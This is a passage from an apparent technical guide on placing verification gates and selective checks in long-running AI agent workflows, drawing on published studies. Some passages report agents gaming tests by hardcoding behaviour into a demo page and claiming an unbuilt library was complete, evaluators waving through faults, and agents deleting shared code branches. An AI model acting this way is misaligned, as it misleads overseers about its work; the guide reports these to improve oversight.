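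The third reason is that the next stage depends on the artifact. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured what happens when the artifact is faulty. They built 280 chains of 20 coding requests each from the histories of 140 open-source projects. For each request, an agent received a specification, changed the code and submitted it, and the next request started from the result in a fresh conversation. Hidden tests graded every request, but the agent never saw the results. Agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed. If those tests had missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. On average, the ten models left 51% of the chains fully working.

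The average rose to 59% when agents were told after each failed request that verification had failed and got one attempt at a repair. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, but the share of chains in which a test stopped passing at some point also rose, by 3 to 9 points. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed.

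This setup was more lenient than a real gate, since the chain continued even if the repair failed. A gate that held back faulty work might improve results more, because code that had passed the tests was almost as good a base for the next request as the developers' own code. But the hidden tests came from the projects' developers, and few people who supervise an agent have such a good way to check its work.

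### Setting up a gate

The developer first divides the task into stages that each produce something a verifier can test. A stage that ends with "the agent understands the data" produces nothing testable, so the developer should merge it into the next stage. The earlier formula for spacing checks suggests roughly how many gates are worthwhile, but their exact positions depend on the artifacts.

The developer then writes the criteria before the agent starts, because criteria written afterwards can easily end up describing the work already there. Wrong work should fail a criterion and correct work should pass it, and the developer can test both. Cuadron and Gupta kept a request only if its new tests failed before the original developers' change and passed after it. The distributor can try its criteria on last quarter's finished order table and on a copy with 50 planted duplicates.

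Each criterion needs a verifier. Programs should run first, so that a model judge doesn't use tokens on a table that a program can reject. Afoud and Wu suggest writing a program to check for any fault that a judge keeps finding. In their pilot, a judge rejected an answer that was only a placeholder, and three lines of code were enough to catch that fault afterwards. Some criteria need a person's approval, which a later section covers.

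When the work passes, the harness saves a checkpoint. It should contain the output files and the result of each check, not only the agent's description of them. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* describes a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a time limit stopped a long script before it saved its results. An automatic summary of the session recorded the partial results as complete, and the agent accepted them in the next session.

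Finally, the developer sets a limit on retries and a rule for what happens when the agent reaches it. The rule should allow for errors that began before the last checkpoint. If the duplicates get past the gate after step 8 and the growth figures then fail at step 12, repeating steps 9 to 12 won't remove the duplicates, so the harness has to return to the state after step 4. If the same criterion fails three times in a row, the criterion itself may be wrong, so the harness can stop and send a person the criterion, the three attempts and the evidence.

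### Criteria for the sales report

| Stage | Bad criterion | Better criteria | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch (steps 1–4) | "All the data is there" | For each region, the number of orders equals the database's own count for the quarter. Every order date falls within the quarter. Every currency has an exchange rate. | Program |
| Clean and merge (steps 5–8) | "Data is clean" | The number of orders equals the number fetched minus the number on a saved list of removed duplicates. Every removed order matches one that remains. Each region's sales are within 0.5% of the total in the accounts. | Program |
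| Compute (steps 9–12) | "The figures look right" | Sales by product and sales by region add up to the same total as the order table. The previous quarter's figures match the report sent to clients at the time. | Program |
| Write and send (steps 13–16) | "The report is clear and professional" | Every figure in the text matches a table from step 12. Every explanation of growth cites a source or admits that the cause is unknown. Every recipient is on the client list. | Program, and a model for the explanations |

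If the acceptance criterion is "the data is clean", two people could disagree about whether it has been met, and an agent could declare it met without looking at the data. Better criteria specify what to compare, what to compare it with, and how large a difference is acceptable.

The comparison with the accounts is especially useful because it can reveal faults that nobody predicted. A program that looks for repeated order numbers will miss the duplicates if it wasn't written to handle one region's different number format. The row count will still reconcile, because the agent removed no rows from that region and listed none. But the duplicates will make the region's sales higher than in the accounts.

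Adding criteria catches more faults but, like checking more often, also rejects more good work by mistake. The developer should therefore leave out conditions that don't matter to the next stage or the client.

### When a model writes the criteria

Writing criteria for every task takes time, and a model can do some of it. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system called VeriMAP. A planner model divides the task into subtasks and writes checks for each one before any work starts. Each check is either a short Python program or a plain-language instruction for a model judge. A cheaper model does the work, and each subtask has to pass all its checks. After three failed attempts, the planner writes a new plan and the work restarts, within a limit of five rounds.

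The table shows the share of tasks solved when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 planned the work and GPT-4o mini did it. In the version with a general check, a model judged each result against the subtask's instruction, without specific criteria.

| Tasks | No checks | General check | Planner's checks | GPT-4.1 working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several news articles (MultiHopRAG) | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
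| Short programs (HumanEval) | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| Harder programs (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Competition mathematics (Olympiads) | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |

Accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher with the planner's checks than with the general check, both on the harder programs and on competition mathematics. On the harder programs, the general check had no effect on accuracy. Its false accepts made up 71.6% of the tasks, the same share that the system got wrong, so it apparently accepted every wrong program. The planner's checks reduced false accepts to 23.0% but raised false rejects from zero to 21.6%.

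In one of the mathematics problems, a specific check caught an error that the general check had missed. The agent had to find any number that can never solve a certain equation, whatever the value of a constant in it. It answered −2 and 2 because both made a denominator zero, and the general check accepted this. The planner had written a program that substituted each candidate into the original equation. The program showed that −2 always solves it, and the agent corrected its answer to 2.

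The gain was smallest on the news questions, at 0.6 points. Nearly all the checks there were plain-language instructions, so a model judge had to decide whether the work passed. On these questions, the planner's checks did worse than the general check by 10 points when OpenAI's o3 was the planner and by 14 when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was. On competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 working alone came within half a point of VeriMAP, so the system mostly brought a cheaper model up to the level of its planner.

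Xu, Zhang and colleagues put the extra cost over a single agent at around a tenth of a cent per task. The tasks were short, and retries on a long stage would cost far more.

Rejecting bad work also accounts for only part of the gain. In one variant, the harness passed every result on to the next subtask, whatever the verdict. According to Xu, Zhang and colleagues, this variant still solved 32.0% of the competition problems, compared with 21.4% for the version without checks. One likely reason is that VeriMAP makes every subtask return named values in a fixed format, which developers can require without using gates. Acting on the verdicts added a further nine percentage points.

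### Checks at three levels

Afoud and Wu's VReAct is a more elaborate arrangement based on the V-model of systems engineering, in which engineers work down from the requirements to the overall design and then to the individual parts. They test in the opposite order, first the parts, then how the parts work together, and finally the whole product against the requirements. In the sales report, the requirements would be the client's request, the overall design would be the division into stages, and each part would be a single step.

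How much work the agent repeats depends on the level at which a check fails. If the currency conversion is wrong, the agent redoes step 6. If every regional table is correct but the tables can't be joined because they use different product codes, the agent has to revise the plan.

Afoud and Wu's pilot had 47 runs, all by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but they covered only five questions. In four of the five configurations, the model attempted each question twice. Deterministic checks, which are ordinary programs, rejected work 24 times, and model judges rejected it three times. Programs made eight of the nine corrections without any model calls, but model judges took part in only one configuration, with seven runs. Afoud and Wu counted a correction whenever the agent gave a different answer that passed, whether or not that answer was right.

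The pilot tested single steps and final answers but not the level between them, where milestone gates belong. It does show a risk of dividing a task without checking the division. One of the 12 runs that followed a plan gave the correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 that didn't follow one. Each run was limited to 12 steps, which left about three for each of four subtasks. That was too few to recover from a failed search, and an error in one subtask spoiled those after it.

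### Anthropic's long-running coding agents

Anthropic has described several designs for agents that write software for hours. The company is reporting on its own system, and most of its evidence is examples. In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), an agent first expands a short request into a detailed list of features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had over 200 entries, such as "New chat button creates a fresh conversation", each with steps for testing it. Every feature was initially marked as failing.

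Later agents work on one feature at a time. Each session begins with no memory of the last, so the agent reads a progress file and the history of code changes. It must leave the program working when it finishes. The feature list shows which features still fail. Anthropic introduced it partly because agents that joined a half-finished project sometimes declared the whole job done. The conference organizer AI Engineer (2026) reports that the team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because models were less likely to overwrite it.

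A later design has three agents: a planner, a builder and an evaluator. Before each stage, the builder proposes what it will make and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree on what "done" means. The agreement for one stage, the level editor of a video game maker, had 27 criteria. After the builder finishes, the evaluator uses the running program as a person would. If any score falls below its threshold, the stage fails and the builder receives a list of faults.

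Anthropic compared this system with a single agent on the same one-sentence request for a game maker, using Claude Opus 4.5. In the single agent's game, the characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable game but cost over 20 times as much. Anthropic ran only one comparison, and the engineer who built the system judged it. The planner had also expanded the request to 16 features, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the gates.

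In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer compared its verdicts with his own and rewrote its instructions over several rounds until its verdicts were reasonable.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic removed the stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. A music program built this way took about four hours and cost $124, and the evaluator still found serious gaps, including a record button that didn't work. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the model can't do the task reliably on its own. The same probably holds for gates, so when developers change models, they should test whether they still need each gate.

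### Criteria that miss the requirement

Work can pass every gate and still not be what the client wanted. For example, *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a social app built with Claude that had 140 tests in nine areas. Eleven of them checked that pages for posts displayed correctly, but none submitted a post. Meiklejohn had repeatedly told Claude to write tests without specifying which actions they had to cover.

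*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents? (2026)* found related failures when an agent carried out tasks in business software. The agent sometimes ignored a constraint in its instructions or assumed that it had completed the business task because its code had run successfully.

People usually notice this failure only when they use the result. Suppose the client asked the distributor to leave out sales between its own branches. The report can meet every criterion in the table above and still include them. To prevent this, the developer can go through the request sentence by sentence and write at least one criterion for each requirement. At least one test should also cover the main purpose from start to finish, such as submitting a post and then finding it on the page.

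### Work shaped to pass the gate

An agent that knows the criteria may meet them without delivering the result they are meant to verify. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table as a library, a set of components that other programmers could reuse. Their 222 tests of the table's behaviour ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

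In six runs the agent had no access to the tests. It built real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In 12 other runs the agent could run the tests while it worked but not read their code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests, but in seven of them the agent had written some of the behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was missing or unused. One of the eleven produced no library at all, although the agent listed the library's components as complete in its final message. In the twelfth run, the agent never used the tests, built a real library and passed 161.

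Six of the 12 runs included an instruction to treat the tests as a development aid and not as the goal. Two of those six still had unused components. The study covers one task and two models, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Ma and colleagues replaced a library function with one that does nothing and ran the tests again, which revealed a fault that the scores hadn't shown. In one faulty library, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, so nothing was using the function. In a sound library, 12 of the 29 failed.

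The distributor can do something similar with the sales report by adding 1,000 euros to one order in a copy of the data and rerunning the agent's scripts. If total sales don't rise by 1,000 euros, the total doesn't come from the orders. The developer can also hide some criteria from the agent. Hiding all of them would have a drawback, because the agents without tests left many features unfinished.

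### Parts that pass separately and fail together

In one of Afoud and Wu's runs, the second subtask of a plan returned a person's name, and the third treated it as a region. Each result passed its checks because it was the right kind of answer to its own subtask. A program could have caught the mistake by comparing the type of result one subtask produced with the type the next one expected.

The sales report could fail in the same way if the merged table is in euros and last quarter's figures are in dollars. Both sets of figures would match their sources, but the growth rates would be wrong. The acceptance criteria for the gate after step 12 should therefore require both quarters to use the same currency.

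Later work can also break something that has already passed. Depending on the model, this happened in 23% to 43% of Cuadron and Gupta's unchecked chains, and the broken test usually belonged to one of the agent's own earlier requests. The remedy is to rerun the criteria from earlier gates at each later gate, which takes little effort when the criteria are programs. If an old criterion fails, the developer knows the damage happened after the last gate where it passed.

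### Plans that change midway

Suppose the client asks the agent at step 10 to deduct returned goods from sales. The order table has already passed its gate, but under criteria that no longer apply. The agent may then ignore the request to keep passing, or follow it and fail a check even though its work is correct.

An up-to-date statement of the requirements helps an agent keep existing functions working, but it helps much less with making the requested change. In *Take It From Here (2026)*, coding agents took over existing projects. When they received the correct current requirements instead of only the project's history, the share of attempts that kept existing functions working rose from 51% to 91%. The share that passed the tests for the requested change rose only from 6% to 9%.

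The distributor should change the criteria before the agent changes the work. It then marks the gate after step 8 as not passed and checks the saved table against the new criteria. The table fails because it doesn't include returns. The agent adds the returns and redoes the totals, but doesn't have to fetch the orders again. VeriMAP, by contrast, starts from the beginning whenever it makes a new plan.

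The agent that has to pass a gate should not be able to edit the gate's criteria, because weakening a criterion is often easier than meeting it. A planner that rewrites the checks after a failure creates a similar risk, so the harness should keep the old version and show a person what changed. If requirements are likely to change often, the developer can write detailed criteria only for the next stage, as Anthropic's builder and evaluator did.

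## Choosing a few steps to check

Gates suit tasks that divide into stages, each with something testable at the end, but many runs don't divide so clearly. A coding agent may switch between reading, editing and testing dozens of times, and even in the sales report most of the risk may lie in one or two steps. With *selective checking*, the harness checks only the steps that seem to need it. It can choose them by their position in the workflow, by their phase of work, or by a score from a model that flags doubtful steps. Checking at a fixed interval also leaves most steps unchecked, but the formula that sets the interval treats all steps alike.

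### Counting where failed runs first went wrong

A developer with logs of failed runs can choose which steps to check by counting where the runs failed. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, on Hamel Husain's website, recommends first deciding whether each run met the user's goal, then looking for the step that went wrong using a *transition failure matrix*. Each row is the last successful state, each column is the state where the run first failed, and each cell counts the runs that failed between the two. In an example with an agent that answers questions by querying a database, 12 runs failed between writing a query and executing it, and only 2 between choosing a tool and the planning step after it.

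The matrix is useful when an agent can take different routes. If it always follows the same order, as in the sales report, the last sound step is always the one before the failure, and a list is enough. Suppose the distributor has logs of 200 reports, 42 of them wrong:

| Where the report first went wrong | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fetching data (steps 1–4) | 3 |
| Removing duplicates (step 5) | 16 |
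| Converting currencies and merging products (step 6) | 9 |
| Matching clients and joining tables (steps 7–8) | 2 |
| Computing figures (steps 9–12) | 4 |
| Writing the text and the email (steps 13–15) | 8 |

Steps 5 and 6 account for 25 of the 42 failures. A verifier that catches 80% of wrong work would find 20 of those 25 with two checks per report. The best place to check isn't always the step where the failure first shows up. If a query fails when the database executes it, the fault is often in the query, so the harness should check the query's text before running it. The check on the product merge, by contrast, may have to wait until step 11.

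Raw counts can also mislead because they ignore how often the agent takes each kind of step. If the database agent wrote 1,000 queries but planned only 20 times, 12 query failures are a rate of 1.2% and 2 planning failures are a rate of 10%. Each check on planning would then be far more likely to find an error, although checking queries would rescue more runs. With only 42 failures, the true share that begin at step 5 could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half, so the developer should test the chosen positions on new runs.

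Someone has to read the logs to fill in the table, and models are poor at finding the decisive error in a long log. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents AgentRx, which does part of this work. It turns tool definitions and written policies into executable rules, tests every step against them, and looks for the first error the run could not recover from. On 115 hand-labelled failed runs, it was 23.6% better at locating that step than a model prompted to find it.

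### Damaging one step at a time

Natural failures accumulate slowly, and a new workflow has none on record. *Sherlock*, a system from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, plants faults instead. It measures how much damage an error does at each node of the workflow's graph, where a node is one subtask:

1. It runs the workflow normally and records the final result. The model's randomness setting is at zero, so that later differences come from the fault and not from chance.
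2. It damages one node. In 53% of cases it replaces the node's output with a faulty one, in 29% it changes the node's instructions, and in 19% it removes some or all of the history that the node receives. These shares follow Cemri and colleagues' counts of how real multi-agent runs fail.
3. It reruns everything after that node and measures how far the accuracy of the final result falls.
4. It averages the fall over all the faults planted at that node.

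In over 15,000 runs of more than 100 workflows, faults in the final node did the most damage because nothing after it could repair them. Faults in the first node did the second most, since a misread instruction affects everything that follows. Faults in middle nodes did the least, though the damage rose with the number of inputs a node combined. The number of later nodes that used a node's output made almost no difference.

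The resulting rule uses only the shape of the graph. If k checks are allowed, the system checks the final node, then the first, then the others, starting with those that combine the most inputs. If the sales report's three regional fetches are separate nodes that feed step 5, step 5 ranks high among those other nodes. With the same number of checks, this rule gave higher accuracy than spacing the checks evenly or placing them at random.

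By this ranking, a developer who can run only one check should put it at the end. But according to *How do I evaluate complex multi-step workflows?* (2025) on Husain's site, hamel.dev, improving early stages has more impact because errors cascade, which suggests checking early instead. Both can be true, depending on how often later steps repair an early error. They often did in *Sherlock*'s workflows, but in the sales report nothing after step 5 removes the duplicates.

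The fault experiment also leaves out how often each step goes wrong. An error's expected harm is its probability multiplied by its damage, and planting faults measures only the damage. If step 5 fails in 8% of runs and the layout step in 0.5%, step 5 is the better one to check even if a layout error does twice as much damage. The count of failed reports reflects both factors, so it is the better guide once a developer has enough logs.

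### What the checks in Sherlock do

*Sherlock* reports an average accuracy gain of 18.3% over the same workflows without verifiers. Any of its verifiers can replace a node's answer as well as accept or reject it. They include a round of self-criticism, criticism by a larger model, a vote among several answers, a judge that compares answers from two models, and a debate. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did the original work, while the larger critic had 70 billion parameters. Part of the gain therefore comes from extra attempts and a more capable model, and the verifiers would have less to correct if a current model did the work.

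A check by one of these verifiers took up to 28.9 times as long as the work it examined and cost up to 53.2 times as much. The most expensive verifier was not always the best, so the system trains a small model to pick one for each node by weighing the expected gain against the cost. This lowered the cost of verification by 26% compared with AFlow, a method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error.

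A verifier that is badly matched to its job can sharply lower accuracy. On one set of tool-use tasks, Llama got 65.8% right without verification. Accuracy fell to 39.7% when a judge model combined several attempts into a new answer, but rose to 71.4% when the same judge only picked one of the attempts. The judge model was specialized for grading and often failed to follow the required format when it had to write an answer.

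### Checking while the agent carries on

An agent can keep working while a check runs. In *Sherlock*, when a node finishes, its verifier starts in the background while the next nodes work from the unchecked output. If the verifier leaves the output unchanged, the system keeps the later work. If the verifier revises it, the system may have to discard and redo any work that used the old version. The agent can only get as far ahead as the verifier's running time allows.

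Suppose a check on the order table takes as long as three steps and leaves the table unchanged 80% of the time. If the agent waits for the check, every report takes three step-lengths longer. If it carries on with steps 6 to 8 during the check, it loses no time in 80% of reports. In the other 20%, it discards those three steps and finishes no later than if it had waited. Background checking therefore saves an average of 2.4 step-lengths per report, but wastes the compute used for an average of 0.6 steps and for any checks already started on the discarded steps.

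*Sherlock* measured how long the workflow took to produce a result and how long until that result had passed its checks. The table gives the average reduction in both times compared with waiting for each verifier.

| Tasks | Time to an unchecked result | Time to a checked result |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (CoTCollection) | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| Mathematics (OMEGA) | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 62.9% | 48.7% |

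The paper's headline figure of 48.7% is the best of the three. A client who needs a checked report should look at the right-hand column.

The harness also has to decide when a revision is big enough to justify a rollback. For ordinary text and tool calls, *Sherlock* compares the wording of the old and new outputs, because this takes under 0.05 seconds while asking a model takes two or three. For code and mathematics, the system always rolls back, because similar wording gave almost no indication of whether two answers were equivalent. The order table would also need a rollback after any revision, because removing 212 duplicates from several thousand rows would leave it looking nearly identical but change every total.

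Programs suit background checks because they finish quickly. *interwhen* (2026) has a model translate a written policy into a formal specification and then into checking code. The checks run alongside the model and interrupt it only when they detect a violation. Mathematical tools confirm that the code matches the specification, but a person still has to judge whether the specification matches the policy.

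### Choosing by phase or by score

In coding, the same kind of step can come early or late, so position is a poor guide to which steps to check. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of choosing steps on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that Bai and colleagues used. In this study, checking a step means comparing candidate actions, without reviewing or rolling back work already done.

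For the choice by phase, a model with 27 billion parameters labelled each proposed action as planning, exploring, fixing, validating or closing (declaring the problem solved and wrapping up). For the choice by score, Zou and colleagues used their small trained model, with 4 billion parameters. It writes a short checklist for the agent's proposed action, then scores the action from 0 to 1. If the score falls below a threshold, the same model picks among the agent's alternatives.

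The table shows results for the agent model MiniMax-M2.7. Cost is relative to a run without checks.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring phase only | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Fixing phase only | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Validating phase only | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
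| Closing phase only | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| Steps that the trained model flags | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Nearly every step, and the agent knows about the verifier | 99% | 70.2% | 1.40 |

One of the problems shows why the closing phase could be worth checking. An agent had to correct how a program reads physical units. In all four attempts, it found the fault, fixed it, regenerated a file that the fix depended on, and saw its tests pass. In two of them, it then left that file out of its submission while tidying up, and both failed. The final check should therefore examine exactly what the agent will submit, after any cleanup.

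Stopping too soon is a related fault. Researchers at IBM and UC Berkeley studied agents on enterprise IT tasks and found that one model often quit just before solving the problem or got stuck in loops. They recommend requiring evidence from a tool before an agent can finish, and keeping the stopping rule outside the model.

Zou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons three times and added a second agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also tested choosing among three finished runs. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the relative cost.

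| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 75.5% at 1.00 | 72.6% at 1.00 |
| Every step, the agent's own model chooses | 75.3% at 3.35 | 72.7% at 3.99 |
| Every step, a small untrained model chooses | 76.4% at 2.26 | 72.5% at 2.03 |
| Best of three finished runs, the agent's own model chooses | 75.9% at 3.50 | 74.3% at 4.19 |
| Steps that the trained model flags | 77.2% at 1.09 | 74.3% at 1.13 |
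| Perfect choice among three finished runs | 82.2% at 3.00 | 80.6% at 3.00 |

A perfect chooser would gain seven or eight points from three runs, but the real one gained less than half a point with MiniMax and under two with DeepSeek, at more than three times the cost of a single run. The trained model did at least as well in both cases and cost about a tenth more than a single run.

### How much of the difference is chance

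An agent's score changes by about one percentage point, or five tasks, when it repeats the same 500 problems. MiniMax's three runs without checks had a spread of 1.4 points. Each row for phases, intervals and the informed agent comes from a single run. Checking only the closing phase led to eight more solved tasks than checking every fifth step, which is too small a difference to show that one placement is better. The ranking of the four phases could also easily be due to chance.

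The trained model was tested in three runs per setting, and the results suggest a small improvement but don't establish one. If the reported spreads are standard deviations and the method made no difference, a gap as large as MiniMax's 1.7 points would arise by chance about one time in six, and one as large as DeepSeek's about one time in twelve. The DeepSeek result is more convincing because Zou and colleagues had tuned the thresholds for MiniMax on 202 of the 500 test tasks, then used a common threshold for DeepSeek.

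Another variant used a version of the small model trained to give only a score. It flagged 0.45% of MiniMax's steps, or about one step in every five runs, so its checks could have affected at most a fifth of the tasks. The variant still reached 76.9%. The small model may have picked exactly the right steps, but some of the gain over 75.5% is probably luck in the runs without checks.

The benchmark also makes these results less certain. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training. It had also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, close to the 89 that the perfect chooser left unsolved with MiniMax. Bad tests may therefore explain the ceiling as much as bad work does. They affect every row, so they don't favour one placement,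 but they leave less room for any check to show a benefit.

The differences in cost are much too large to be due to chance. Checking every step cost two to four times as much as not checking, while the trained model added 9% to 13%. Zou and colleagues leave out the cost of the small model, although it reads the history and scores an action at every step, and the cost of the model that labels the phases. They also report that checking every step, with three proposals each, cost 2.16 times as much in one experiment and 3.35 times as much in another, for what appears to be the same setting. But even using the lower figure, the small model would have to cost more than the agent itself for its total to match that of checking every step.

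The agent also did worse when it knew about the verifier. In this version, it could call the verifier as a tool, knew that the verifier would choose among its proposals, and was told to vary them. It solved 26 fewer tasks with three proposals per step and 31 fewer with five. Each figure comes from a single run, but the drops are several times the usual spread. The agent departed most from its normal course early on, when it would usually move from exploring to fixing. The instruction to vary its proposals, rather than the knowledge of being checked, may have caused the drop. Either way, the remedy is to let the harness do the checking without involving the agent.

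### Why checking every step costs so much

Checking can offset its own overhead if better decisions make the run shorter. MiniMax's runs fell from 46 steps to 39 when every step was checked. Zou and colleagues calculated how much shorter the runs would have to be to offset the overhead completely.

Suppose reading accounts for 80% of an ordinary run's cost and writing for 20%, and cached text costs a fifth of the normal price. At a checked step the agent writes three proposals instead of one and rereads the history twice at the discount. The verifier then reads the history at full price and writes twice as much as the agent normally would. If x is the cost of reading, y the cost of writing and c the share of steps checked, a run of the same length costs

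x(1 + 0.4c) + y(1 + 2c) + c(x + 2y).

| Share of steps checked | Cost at the same length | Shortening needed to break even | Shortening needed if the verifier is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.92 | 66% | 42% |
| 15% | 1.29 | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 1.10 | 9% | 3% |

Zou and colleagues observed a shortening of at most 19%. At these prices, checking every step would therefore cost more than it saves, even with a free verifier, but checking one step in twenty could save more than it costs.

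Checking more steps didn't improve accuracy either. On the 202 tasks used for tuning, the agent solved 72.3% when the version of the verifier that gives only a score checked 0.47% of steps, 67.2% when it checked every step, and 68.5% without checks. Zou and colleagues suggest that the verifier's training explains this. They trained it on clearly different actions from weak and strong models and removed near-duplicates, but during a run all the proposals come from one model and may differ only slightly. A verifier trained this way can recognize a bad action but still choose poorly between two similar ones.

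Its training labels are also questionable. A stronger model, GPT-5.6, scored about 30,000 actions after seeing the result of each, and the small model learned to predict those scores without seeing the results. In a case study of this kind of grading, the agent had to correct how a program classifies web addresses. Judges without a checklist chose edits that would have broken other behaviour. A judge with a checklist chose to test the reported addresses first, which Zou and colleagues count as correct. But the log shows that the agent had already run that test and confirmed the fault. The judge suggested in its summary that the fault might no longer exist.

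### How often to check during a mathematical search

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of how often to check, because a solution has no side effects and the harness can branch it at any point. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a model develop many partial solutions in parallel while a process reward model scored them and dropped the weakest. They varied the number of steps (each roughly a paragraph) between scorings. Scoring after every step is called beam search, and scoring only finished solutions is called best-of-N.

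The best interval between checks depended on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest model tested, did best with a check every three steps on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It reached about 88%, compared with 87.5% with a check at every step, and used roughly a quarter of the compute. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker general model, did best with a check at every step. The scores from these checks often changed very little, with more than half of the differences over two steps below 1% of the scale, so many checks provided little new information.

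Chen and colleagues then used 250 other problems to choose an interval for each level of difficulty, and tested these intervals with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Compute is in relative units.

| Method | Accuracy, 64 solutions | Compute | Accuracy, 256 solutions | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every step | 87.0% | 12,010 | 88.8% | 48,042 |
| Check every step, more varied search | 89.2% | 12,010 | 89.5% | 48,042 |
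| Check finished solutions only | 87.6% | 11,952 | 87.2% | 47,808 |
| Interval chosen by difficulty | 90.1% | 6,145 | 90.4% | 28,189 |

This method beats the better of the two every-step methods by only 0.9 points, or four or five problems, but it uses about half the compute. Most of the saving comes from the model writing fewer steps, not from the verifier. At each check, the model writes four alternative next steps, and only the survivors continue. With a check every three steps, the model writes two steps for each step of progress instead of four. An agent that makes a single attempt, which is then accepted or rejected, wouldn't save anything this way.

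Within MATH-500, harder problems needed more frequent checks, but on the still harder AIME competition problems, less frequent checks often did better. Chen and colleagues suggest that the AIME problems benefit from a broader search, or that the verifier's scores are less reliable on them. They also found that, with a large enough budget, a bigger verifier used at every second step beat a smaller one used at every step.

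Chen and colleagues found that sparser checks became more competitive as the budget grew, but Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) later argued in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* that larger budgets favor finer checks. Their evidence is weak. They write that step-level checks work better at a high budget on both easy and hard problems, but in their own results on the easy ones, step-level checks scored 87.4% and checking finished solutions scored 89.7%. They also compare two different verifiers, so their results don't separate the effect of checking frequency from the quality of the scores. Their largest reported gain, 3.4 points on AIME, is one problem out of 30.

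In both papers, models of at most 7 billion parameters wrote the solutions. The papers' most useful result for agents is that the right frequency of checking depends on the model, just as the need for gates does.

### Testing a score before relying on it

A model that flags doubtful steps can only help with the errors it flags. Before giving the model control of a run, the developer can use labelled logs to measure what share of errors it flags. In the earlier sample of 100 sales reports, 24 of the 1,600 steps contained an error that stayed and mattered. A model that flags 4% of steps would flag 64, and 64 steps chosen at random would include about one of the 24 errors.

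Suppose it includes 12, and a closer check catches 80% of what the model flags. If every repair succeeds and no correct work is rejected, the rate of harmful errors falls from 1.5% to 0.9% per step, and the share of correct reports rises from 79% to 87%. Closer checks at every step would raise that share to 95%. Selective checking achieves less than half of that gain here, with one twenty-fifth as many closer checks.

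The developer should also compare the model with a simple rule. In the distributor's count of failures, the rule "check steps 5 and 6" covers 60% of the wrong reports without a model. A trained score is more likely to be useful in work such as coding, where nobody can predict which step will matter.

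## Checking before an action that cannot be undone

Counts of past failures and scores from a model help identify the steps where an agent is most likely to go wrong. At step 16 of the sales report, when the agent emails clients, the consequences of an error matter more than its likelihood. Restoring an earlier state of the run can't unsend an email, recall a payment or recover a deleted record that nobody backed up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that agents do take such steps by mistake, for example by deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction.

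The formula for spacing checks doesn't work for actions that cannot be undone, because it counts only the work the agent has to redo after an error. When an agent sends a wrong email, the harm the email does matters more than the redone work, and a check one step later is as useless as a check fifty steps later. The check has to come before the action, wherever the action falls in the run.

### What makes an action reversible

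Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent has the authority to restore that state without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An email to clients can never meet the last condition, even if the mail program can delete the message. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a rule for each.

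| Class | Example from the sales report | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Querying a regional database | Act |
| Restorable | Overwriting a table that the harness has saved | Act, then notify |
| Compensable at a known cost | Buying exchange-rate data that the supplier will take back for a small fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing who can open the client folder | Ask every time |
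| Irreversible | Emailing the report to clients | Never act without approval |

An undo command doesn't guarantee that an action can be undone. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague edited it afterwards, and the harness restored the saved original, which erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's edit when it was in a different paragraph, but a person had to resolve edits to the same line. An action can therefore become harder to undo as other people build on it.

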